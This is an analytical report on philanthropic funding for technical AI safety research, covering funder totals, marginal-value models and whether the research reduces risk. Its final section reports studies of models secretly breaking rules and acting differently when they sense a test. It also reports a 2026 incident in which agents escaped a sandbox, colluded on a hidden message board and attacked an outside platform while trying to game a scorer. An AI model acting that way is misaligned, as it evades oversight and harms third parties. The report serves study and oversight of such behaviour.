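# Funding technical AI safety research: whether more money is a good investment now, and how to judge the timing

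## What is the question, and how much money does the field already receive?

A donor who wants to make advanced AI less dangerous can fund technical safety research now, fund policy work now, or invest the money and give later. Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. For most of the field's short history, a few foundations funded nearly all of this research outside the AI companies, and hardly anyone else had reason to consider the choice.

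That has changed. The largest of those foundations, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), doubled its commitments between 2024 and 2025 and expects to nearly triple them in 2026. Far more may follow if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock-market listings. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive projects about $40 billion a year of new American philanthropy in that case, across all causes.

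Money already in the field makes the next gift less needed, but the effect of money still to come is less clear. It could make a gift today redundant, or unusually useful if the field has to grow before it can use any of the later money.

### The terms of the choice

Technical research includes work on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a trained model produce which behaviour. Researchers on adversarial robustness search for inputs that make a model fail. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has found critical vulnerabilities this way even in systems that outperform people. Researchers on AI control, an agenda pioneered by the nonprofit Redwood Research, start from the pessimistic assumption that a model may be working against its operators, and study what monitoring and restrictions would still keep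 it from doing damage.

Policy work, also called AI governance, is research, advice, advocacy and political activity aimed at the rules and institutions that govern AI. Drafting a liability law for AI developers is one example. Some work could count as either policy work or technical research. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI is setting up a "technical governance" division to develop ways of verifying what AI developers claim about the safety of their systems. How such work is classified will affect the funding totals.

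Marginal funding is the next dollar added to what a field already spends, as opposed to the average dollar. For example, in July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new programme with $1 million to give, closed a round that drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money covered 33, at about $30,000 each, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The average quality of those 33 projects is a measure of the round's success, but a donor deciding whether to add money needs to know how good the thirty-fourth project would be.

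The thirty-fourth project is normally worse than the ones before it, because a competent funder picks the best first. Economists call this diminishing returns. How much worse it is is an empirical question, but the ranking of 581 applications for small sums can't have been very precise, so the thirty-fourth project may be about as good as several that were funded.

A funder's funding bar is the lowest expected benefit per dollar at which it will still make a grant. The bar can be high even when money is plentiful. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", because it wants to prioritize its most important bets.

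Absorptive capacity is a different limit: how much money a field can spend in a given period before extra spending achieves little. For example, FAR.AI had more than $30 million in new commitments but planned to take about a year to grow from 15 researchers to somewhat over 30. A field can therefore have many good long-term uses for money but few that it can start on this quarter.

Timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI, or some stated milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Timelines affect nearly every question in this report. If transformative AI comes in 2029, a fund that starts paying out in 2035 will start too late. If it comes in 2050, a donor who spends everything now may be funding studies of systems that nobody will use by then. The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grantmaking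 reports having shorter timelines than before, but holds that most of the foundation's work is also worth doing if timelines are long.

### What the foundations give

Foundations, AI companies and governments all pay for safety research. The foundations leave the best records, so they come first.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (the training programmes, events and fellowships that bring people into the field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and says it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

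Multiplying the August figure by twelve would not give a reliable annual total, because large grants make funding vary widely from month to month. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. These include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood.

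Still, the change of scale is real. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, as it then was, spent about $46 million on AI safety and was probably the largest funder in the world. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which then gave away mainly the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, about $4 million. From 2014 to 2024 the combined giving of the main funds grew by something like $13 million in an average year. Coefficient's commitments alone grew by $183 million between 2024 and 2025. (The older figures use a narrower idea of AI safety than Coefficient's portfolio, so the growth is somewhat smaller than it looks. It would take a very large correction to make it small.)

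Past funding also shows the risk of relying on a single source. The FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. That November, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt, and grantees had to return many of the later donations.

The figures in the table below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of a running digest of the main funders by Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information. "Spent" means the money has been paid out. "Committed" means the funder approved or recommended grants, some payable over several years. "Expected" covers plans, targets and extrapolations.

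| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m committed | $1bn expected | AI safety, security, policy and fieldbuilding, plus a fund for other work on global catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m expected | "AI resilience": biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60m spent, by donors it advises | $200m expected | Grants that it recommends to large donors, and its own funds |
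| Macroscopic | $30m spent | up to $100m expected | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems; the 2026 ceiling covers all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m expected, over $60m of it raised by August | Safety and governance capacity in Europe and Asia, international cooperation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m committed | $64m committed | Mostly AI risk, including efforts to restrict AI |
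| Lightcone Commons | none; launched July 2026 | $45m expected | Projects that part-time evaluators recommend to several donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m spent (estimate) | $40m expected | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m committed | $20m expected | Academic research |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0.01m spent | $11m expected, $9.1m of it spent by 1 November | People entering the field and small new projects, biosecurity included |
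| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m expected, from €50m committed over three to seven years | Individuals and early-stage organisations |
| Manifund | $6m spent | $8m expected, $7m of it spent by 1 November | Public project proposals |
| Transformative AI Fund (until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m spent | $4m expected | Small grants for technical safety, governance, fieldbuilding and forecasting |

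The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total and a little over half of the 2026 total.

Most of the figures in the 2026 column are expectations, and expectations in this field have a mixed record. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. In an August 2026 job posting, also gone, Longview said only that the year would be "substantially bigger" than 2025, and no page now on its site gives a target for 2026. Manifund's figure of $40 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund comes from private communications, while Trace, Manifund's own grants database, estimates $25 million. The Navigation Fund, a foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived, and the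 announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

But some forecasts have been too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that its main 2026 round would recommend between $14 million and $28 million, and it recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which evaluators advise a group of donors, first expected $15–25 million for its first round and now expects about $45 million. So the estimated total for 2026 could well be off by hundreds of millions of dollars, and it isn't clear in which direction.

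### What companies and governments spend

The table leaves out the AI companies' own safety teams. This is a large omission because those teams work on the newest models with the companies' own computers, and a donor would want to know how much of the field's work they already do. The evidence on what they cost is poor.

A rough calculation from 2023, now only of historical interest, put combined spending on safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the number of people on those teams by a median salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. The figure was probably too low even then, because the companies use far more computing power per researcher than the nonprofits whose accounts supplied the overhead rate.

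*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) concludes from a rough estimate of staffing that the people who work on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and that spending on these roles appears tiny next to spending on more powerful systems. If the plane has 300 seats and each passenger costs $600,000 a year, as the 2023 calculation assumed for OpenAI and Anthropic, the total is $180 million a year. This figure is unreliable because it multiplies a figure of speech by an old salary estimate and leaves out computing power, which may well cost more than the people do. Still, it suggests that company spending could plausibly rival everything the foundations other than Coefficient gave in 2025, or exceed it several times over.

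Another approach counts publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures what share of the AI companies' published research concerns safety, and compares the result with the common belief among safety researchers that Anthropic does the most, followed by OpenAI and DeepMind. The measurement may be of little use to a donor even if it is accurate. A version of the paper posted to a discussion forum acknowledges that the link between what it measures and what is of interest is dubious. A company can publish a cheap safety paper and withhold an expensive one. It can also publish less about its commercial work for fear of competitors, which raises its safety share even if it has hired no more safety researchers.

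Estimates of safety funding also depend on what counts as safety research, which better data would not settle. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly out of safety research and became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. An AI company could reasonably record the cost of such work under either safety or product development.

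Government funding is irregular. In 2023 the United Kingdom announced £100 million for a taskforce that grew into its AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project now pools more than £27 million from several backers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024. AI Forge, a joint programme of the foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

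These programmes combine public and private money. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million, and the backers of the Alignment Project include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power rather than money to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, a contribution it valued at $250 million over five years. Whether that should be counted with salary grants depends on whether the researchers would have bought that much computing power with cash.

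### Why the totals disagree

The funders' public grant lists are incomplete, sometimes by a wide margin. When Manifund last counted, Coefficient's two relevant lists showed $240.6 million and $46.3 million for 2026. The total of $287 million covers most of a year but is less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. The lists omit the Resolution and Redwood grants, as well as $10 million for an institute that is to bring leading mathematicians into safety research. Listed totals can also fall. In two weeks of autumn 2026, the 2025 total on one list dropped from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

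Small funders' public records are also incomplete. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database is missing about 123 of the 823 grants in the fund's own payout chart. The missing grants are worth about $4.9 million.

A second difficulty is that grants are often committed in one year and spent over several. Coefficient's renewed support for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is $68 million over three years. Someone counting commitments may enter all of it under 2026, though only about a third would be spent that year. When a foundation is growing fast and making longer grants, as Coefficient is, it commits much more each year than its grantees spend on research. The OpenAI Foundation also counts approved grant agreements towards its goal of $1 billion within a year across all its programmes. By late September 2026, it had approved more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million.

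Money also passes through several organisations, and each may report it. FAR.AI's $30 million came from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others, so adding grantees' announcements to funders' reports counts it twice. Funders' own totals can overlap too. By 1 November, the Tactical Opportunities Fund had made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, whose own total for the year was then $7 million. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone's first round. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and later transferred a grant programme to it, with money to run it.

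Manifund thinks that such repeats do not change the overall picture much, which seems right for the totals. They matter more for judging how independent the funders are of one another. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also pays for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026, and he is a founding donor of Lightcone Commons. The table's rows for these three funders therefore draw partly on the same source of money.

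Suppose a donor gives FAR.AI $1 million that Coefficient would otherwise have given. FAR.AI ends up with the same amount, and Coefficient has $1 million left for its next choice. The donor has in effect funded that choice without knowing what it is. This effect is called fungibility.

The largest disagreement is over what to count. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money goes partly to Tallinn's priorities, which include liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches. Some of that work needs engineers, but much of it is policy. Macroscopic names only one AI programme, governance. Astralis funds legal and diplomatic institutes. The OpenAI Foundation's "resilience" money covers defences against biological attacks and the effects of AI on young people. Technical safety research in the strict sense gets some fraction of the money in each of these rows, but that fraction can't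 be determined from the funders' published totals.

Critics of the field include the most in their funding totals. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping the groups that warn of catastrophe from AI, and she says hundreds of them promote strict regulation or even a moratorium. Fortune (2025) reported that she traced more than $1 billion for efforts to study or mitigate existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that the public's distrust of the technology was manufactured.

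Weiss-Blatt's number is plausible. A year later, Trace, which comes from people who want the field to grow, listed $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders, so a few of the largest donors could well account for more than $1 billion. But both figures are totals over many years (Trace includes grants going back to 2007), and a donor who reads either as annual spending will badly overestimate how well funded the field is. Weiss-Blatt's count also combines money for studying a risk with money for campaigning about it. That suits her question of where a political movement gets its money, but it can't be used to estimate how much interpretability research exists.

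A single donation can also greatly change such tallies. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its advocacy, received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million at the time. Including it adds more to any historical total than the whole 2025 column of the table above. Organisations can also hold donations for years before spending them. The institute's grants for 2025 came to $7.1 million.

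The choice of definition has a fairly small effect on the 2025 total. Replacing the $409 million from Coefficient's public lists with the $351 million it reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding lowers the column's total from $566 million to about $508 million. Half a billion dollars is therefore a fair working figure for philanthropic giving to AI safety in the broad sense that year, though technical research itself received less. The range for 2026 is wider, between $1 billion and $2 billion, and a good part of that money will pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

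## How can the value of one more grant be estimated?

The usual estimate of a grant's value is the product of four quantities: the probability that AI causes a catastrophe if nobody pays to prevent it, the largest share of that probability that research could remove, the fraction of that share that the grant would remove, and the value of what would be lost in the catastrophe.

Suppose the probability that AI kills everyone is 1%, and research could remove half of that risk. If we count only the 340 million people in the United States and value each life at $10 million, about the figure American agencies use when they set safety rules, removing that half would be worth $17 trillion. If the next $100 million removes one ten-thousandth of the removable risk, the benefit is $1.7 billion, or $17 for each dollar. If it removes one millionth, the benefit is $17 million, or 17 cents for each dollar.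 A donor can't work out which case is real from the size of the stakes, because they are $17 trillion in both.

Marginal value, the benefit added by the next dollar, is the slope of a curve that plots total benefit against total spending. The height of the curve is what all the money so far has achieved. A field whose first $500 million solved its main problem sits high on a flat stretch, so more money there does little. Another field may have achieved almost nothing yet but be on a steep stretch, for example because it is about to afford its first decent laboratory. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) distinguishes curves of this kind from the cruder idea of a "funding gap", a sum that an organisation is said to need. A donor who thinks only in gaps will tend to overlook that dollars below the target usually differ in value and that money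 above it usually still does some good.

### How fast the value falls

A common assumption is that marginal value is proportional to spending raised to the power minus *e*:

value of the next dollar = *k* × *S*^(−*e*)

Here *S* is spending, *k* is a constant that sets the units, and *e* measures how quickly opportunities get worse. The constant cancels when one compares two levels of spending. For example, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and is expected to commit $1 billion in 2026, about a sixfold increase. The table shows how that increase changes the value of the next dollar.

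| Exponent *e* | Growth in spending that halves the value of the next dollar | Value of the next dollar at $1 billion, compared with $168 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 6.3-fold | 51% |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 41% |
| 1 | 2-fold | 17% |
| 2 | 1.4-fold | 3% |

So two donors who agree on every dollar spent can disagree about whether the next one has kept 41% of its value or 3%.

A forum post, *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, derives the formula from how much the projects a funder could support vary in benefit per dollar. The funder ranks all the projects on this measure and funds them from the top. If accepting projects half as good always doubles the money the funder can spend, *e* is 1. If it quadruples the money, because there are many more middling projects than excellent ones, *e* is 0.5. If it adds only 41%, *e* is 2. In general, if the money the funder can spend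 on projects with a benefit per dollar of *q* or better is proportional to *q*^(−*a*), then *e* = 1/*a*.

The 0.375 in the table is the value Coefficient assumed in 2021 for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. Coefficient leaned towards logarithmic returns (*e* = 1) for its grantmaking in general. A lower number for global health makes sense because a charity that has found a cheap way to save lives can often do the same thing in the next district, while a research group that has solved a problem has to move on to a different one.

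The case for *e* = 1 in research comes largely from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed a "law of logarithmic returns". In one of his examples, a field has 100 problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers solve the easiest first. After a while, each doubling of total spending solves about 14 more problems, whether from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. He presents the law as a rough first approximation, similar in status to Moore's law.

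He also gives reasons to doubt it. Discussing *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, he allows that a different spread may fit a funder who is buying research, since there may be an endless supply of mediocre research to fund, especially once people learn that money is available. He adds that where competent funders have already taken the best opportunities, the best of those left may be about equally good. The curve would then fall slowly for a while.

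Nobody has measured *e* for AI safety. The Future of Life Institute hosts the abstract of an early project that set out to model the marginal cost-effectiveness of money in this field, with estimation of the parameters as a major part of the work. The difficulty is that a measurement needs the benefits of grants at several levels of funding, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. (At *e* = 1 or above the formula also makes the very first dollar infinitely valuable. It is fit for comparing two levels of spending, and not for valuing a field from scratch.)

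The choice of *S* can matter as much as the exponent. The example uses one funder's yearly commitments, which is reasonable if each year brings new projects and the other funders grow in step. But if a solved problem stays solved, *S* should be all spending to date by all funders, which grows more slowly. If a field has spent $2.5 billion so far and now adds $1 billion, then at *e* = 1 the next dollar is worth 71% as much as it was before the addition.

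The curve also moves over time, because new kinds of AI systems bring new problems, some of them easy, and new methods make old problems cheaper to solve. AI control, for example, gave funders a whole set of new experiments to pay for once researchers had the idea of testing whether monitoring would hold against a hostile model. To make up for the sixfold growth in money, opportunities at every level of spending would have to become 2.4 times as good at *e* = 0.5, six times as good at *e* = 1, and about 35 times as good at *e* = 2. A 2.4-fold improvement seems quite possible over two years in a field this young, but a 35-fold improvement would need something like a scientific revolution.

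### Jones's estimate for a whole society

The best-known attempt at the whole calculation is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). It begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Perhaps, then, society should be willing to give up at least as much to reduce the risk from AI.

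In his model, a typical person lives through a dangerous period of ten years. Each year she spends part of her income on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, either AI kills everyone or she enjoys the rest of her life. She should keep spending on risk reduction until the last dollar's reduction in risk, multiplied by the value of her remaining life, is worth no more to her than consuming that dollar. Her decision, like a donor's, therefore depends on the slope of the curve.

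In Jones's central case, the risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, which lowers the total from 1% to 0.75%. Each further year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains. The central case also assumes that a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times a year's consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Jones picks a middling value for the effectiveness of spending, rather than deriving it from evidence on what research achieves, and then varies it widely.

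In the central case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9%, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if future people together count as much as everyone alive today. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs and was at least 1% in 65% of them. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

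In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when even the first dollar spent on safety is worth less than the consumption it replaces. As a rule of thumb, Jones multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, the best amount to spend is zero. In the central case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.6 if the spending is five times less effective or the removable share of the risk is five times smaller. The best amount is also zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

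Jones's calculation seems to contain a mistake, at least in the March 2025 version. In the central case, the spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. But the spending is 15.8% of GDP per person a year for ten years, which comes to about $134,000 at the American figure of $85,000 that Jones uses. The cost is therefore about four times the benefit. The equation appears to mix units by including the effect of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it included all ten years of lost consumption, the product in the rule of thumb would be 0.3, and the best level of spending would be zero in the central case and in far more than a third of the simulations.

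Jones's broad conclusion holds if the risk is higher. With his other central assumptions and the full cost, some spending is worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the survey's two medians, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. So he has a good case for very large spending if one accepts the median AI researcher's survey answer, but he is wrong to believe the case also holds for someone who puts the risk at 1%.

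### From the social total to the next gift

Even if society should spend hundreds of billions, far more than it does now, that doesn't necessarily mean the next philanthropic dollar is a bargain, for several reasons. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post summarising Jones's paper, has a title that suggests this inference ("3 OOMs" means three orders of magnitude, a factor of a thousand).

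Jones chose his curve to describe sums on the scale of a year's GDP, about $31 trillion. For the much smaller sums that philanthropists spend, the curve is almost a straight line. Even the first trillion dollars lowers its slope by only about 2%, so in his model the value of the next dollar is practically the same after $168 million as after $1 billion. In terms of the earlier formula, Jones has in effect set *e* to zero for small sums. That is fine for his purpose, but it leaves out easy early wins and how fast they run out, which matter to a donor. If such wins exist, the next philanthropic dollar could be worth far more than his curve implies.

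Jones also weighs safety against Americans' private consumption, while a philanthropist weighs it against other gifts. One reply to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's model. To match that cost per life among people now alive, $1 billion of safety research would have to lower the chance that all eight billion die by about one in 40,000. On Jones's central curve, it lowers that chance by about one in nine million. A donor who took his curve literally and cared only about people now alive would do better to give to global health. Giving weight to future generations could reverse that conclusion, as could believing that a well-chosen $1 billion in this field achieves much more than an average billion out of trillions. Many donors hold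 both views, but neither comes from Jones's calculation.

It's also unclear what the money in the model would be spent on. The Federal Reserve economist Danial Lashkari observed in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, which makes it hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice. In slides from August 2025, Jones himself lists slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as medical research, among the possible strategies. If the best way to spend 8% of GDP is mostly to give up some of the profits from faster AI, the total may include very little extra technical research.

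A large best total also doesn't mean that money will do good however people spend it. In another reply to the forum post, a commenter worries that $100 billion a year from a government could leave the world worse off than spending nothing would, and notes that many people trying to reduce the risk already accuse each other of increasing it. The real curve can have a negative slope, which Jones rules out by assuming that more spending always reduces risk.

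### Safety spending beside capability spending

Many people argue for more funding with a simpler comparison, between what is spent on AI safety and what would be worth spending. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner observe that spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of world output and tiny even beside the AI industry's own research spending. They calculate that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk from AI, even on a very low estimate of that risk, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal".

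Lashkari put AI investment at about 1% of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year. That is about 600 times the roughly $500 million in philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. The two sums aren't directly comparable, since much of the investment buys chips and buildings while safety money mostly pays salaries, but no reasonable adjustment would bring them close.

The ratio does show that safety spending isn't low for lack of resources. A society that can spend $300 billion building AI could spend another billion making it safe. The ratio also fits a familiar economic explanation, that companies tend to do too little safety work because each pays the whole cost of making its models safer while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. That is a reason to think philanthropists could find good opportunities that companies have passed over.

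But the ratio of safety spending to capability spending doesn't measure the value of the next dollar, because capability spending isn't in the formula for that value. If AI companies doubled their orders for chips, the ratio would halve, but the thirty-fourth project on a grantmaker's list would be just as good a piece of research. Capability spending might still affect the value of safety work, but that needs a separate argument. More of it might raise the probability of catastrophe, which would make safety work more valuable, or it might bring dangerous systems sooner and leave less time for the work to be useful.

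A low ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending is a weaker argument for giving more than it sounds, even if risk depends on that ratio, as some people think because they believe safety research has to keep pace with capabilities. If safety spending is $0.5 billion and capabilities spending is $300 billion, an extra $100 million for safety raises the ratio from about 0.17% to 0.20%. If capabilities spending is $600 billion, the same gift raises the ratio by half as much. On this view, a very low ratio means that the situation is bad, but also that a donor can do little to improve it.

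The planner's 10% doesn't measure the value of one more grant. Growiec and Prettner compare a world with the risk to one in which people give up some consumption and the risk is gone. The 10% is therefore what the planner would pay for certain safety, which nobody can currently buy.

Asteroid defence suggests that the size of a budget is a poor guide to its effectiveness. In *Existential AI risk*, her published comment on Jones, Judith Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defence between 2015 and 2024. Her rough guess is that this permanently halved the danger from the relevant asteroids, since NASA learned to find them and showed that a spacecraft can knock one off course. So a very small budget can achieve a lot when the problem is well defined and engineers know what to build. She regards the technology for reducing AI risk as much less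 developed.

Chevalier uses the asteroid budget to gauge willingness to pay. It implies that the United States values an American life at about $0.75 million in this context, a tenth of the benchmark in Jones's model. She suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that each country is tempted to let others pay for protection that covers everyone. If the same holds for AI, governments are unlikely to spend anywhere near Jones's totals soon, which leaves more for philanthropists to fund. How much good their money could do still depends on the slope.

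### When another funder would have paid

So far the next dollar has been the field's next dollar. Because of fungibility, a donor's own dollar can be worth something different.

Suppose a laboratory needs $10 million, and each dollar up to that sum does 10 units of good. A large foundation plans to pay for all of it. The foundation's next-best project, the one it would support if it had slightly more money, does 4 units of good per dollar. A small donor then gives the laboratory $1 million. The foundation responds by paying $9 million instead of $10 million and puts the spare million into its next-best project.

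The laboratory has the same $10 million it would have had without the gift, and the next-best project has an extra $1 million. The gift was therefore worth the 4 units per dollar that money produces at the next-best project, even though it went to a laboratory where a dollar produces 10.

The gift's value depends on what the foundation does. If it ignores the gift and still pays the full $10 million, the laboratory ends up with $11 million, and the gift is worth whatever the eleventh million achieves there, which may be less than 4 units per dollar. If the foundation sets the spare million aside, the gift is worth whatever the foundation eventually achieves with that money. If the foundation had never meant to support the laboratory, the gift is worth 10 units per dollar. A donor who thinks there is an 80% chance that the foundation would have paid and a 20% chance that nobody would have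 can expect 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 units per dollar.

A large funder that ranks its options well will fund them in order until it reaches its funding bar, the minimum benefit per dollar it accepts, so its next-best grant is at about the bar. In global health, the bar is roughly known. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) first based its bar on cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, reasoning that a dollar does about 100 times as much for them as for an average American. It later described a bar of slightly over 2,000 times the benefit of giving a dollar to an American who earns $50,000 a year. AI safety has no such common unit for measuring benefit. A donor whose money replaces Coefficient's in AI safety is in effect funding Coefficient's next-best grant, and has to trust the foundation's judgement about what that grant is worth.

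That isn't necessarily a bad use of money. A grant that narrowly misses a well-staffed foundation's bar may well be better than anything a small donor would find alone. But small donors gain little by spending weeks comparing well-known laboratories, since their money will end up in much the same place whichever one they choose.

Donors who want their own choices to make a difference have to fund what Coefficient won't: projects too small for its staff to examine, work outside its remit, or some of the good proposals it says it will refuse. Its refusal is some evidence against a project, but much weaker evidence if nobody there had time to read the application. The growth of other funders makes it harder to tell what a grant adds. FAR.AI had five funders at once, and a sixth could hardly have known which of them, if any, would give less as a result. Probably the most useful thing a donor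 can do before giving is to ask the grantee who else is considering the same budget, and what it would do with the donor's money if all the others said yes.

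## Does technical safety research reduce the risk?

A grant for safety research lowers the risk from AI only if it produces findings, AI developers use them, and that use makes a catastrophe less likely. No study measures how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. There is fairly good evidence that funding produces findings, mixed evidence that developers use them, and very little evidence about whether this makes a catastrophe less likely.

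### What the research has found

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London group that philanthropists helped to start, tried to train models out of covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave the models written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. On 26 tests that differed from the training material and included more than 180 scenarios, the rate of covert actions fell after training from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

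A thirtyfold drop is large, but after the training, the models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers reduced this awareness in the reasoning, and rarer when they increased it. So some of the improvement may exist only in tests, and the researchers couldn't say how much.

The second example is an investigation of an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. AI agents in those tests escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

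*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution, and the attack seems to have grown out of a shared effort to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could pass anyway.

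Philanthropy paid for much of the capacity behind this report. Stan puts Coefficient's grant to Redwood at $36 million, about half of the two-year commitment that Coefficient reports. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for the analysis. The six days of work by three people cost little compared with the years of donor funding that had made people with the right skills available outside OpenAI.

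The outside investigators seem to have improved the record, although many of the facts would have come out anyway because OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The original plan was a two-day visit, and the first set of transcripts covered about 285 agent runs. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially improved their understanding of what had happened.

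The investigation also had serious limits. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators could say if a removal mattered. They couldn't run the main model involved. Because nobody could read that many transcripts in six days, they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They were slow to catch some of its mistakes and expect that others remain.

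More money would have fixed few of these problems. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would involve, among other things, running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. A donor can pay for more investigators, but only the company or a law can give them the access this requires.

### Whether companies use it

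OpenAI already had a tool that might have stopped the July attack. Its models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and a second AI system can check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had invested substantially in this monitoring and used it on many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests in which the attack began.

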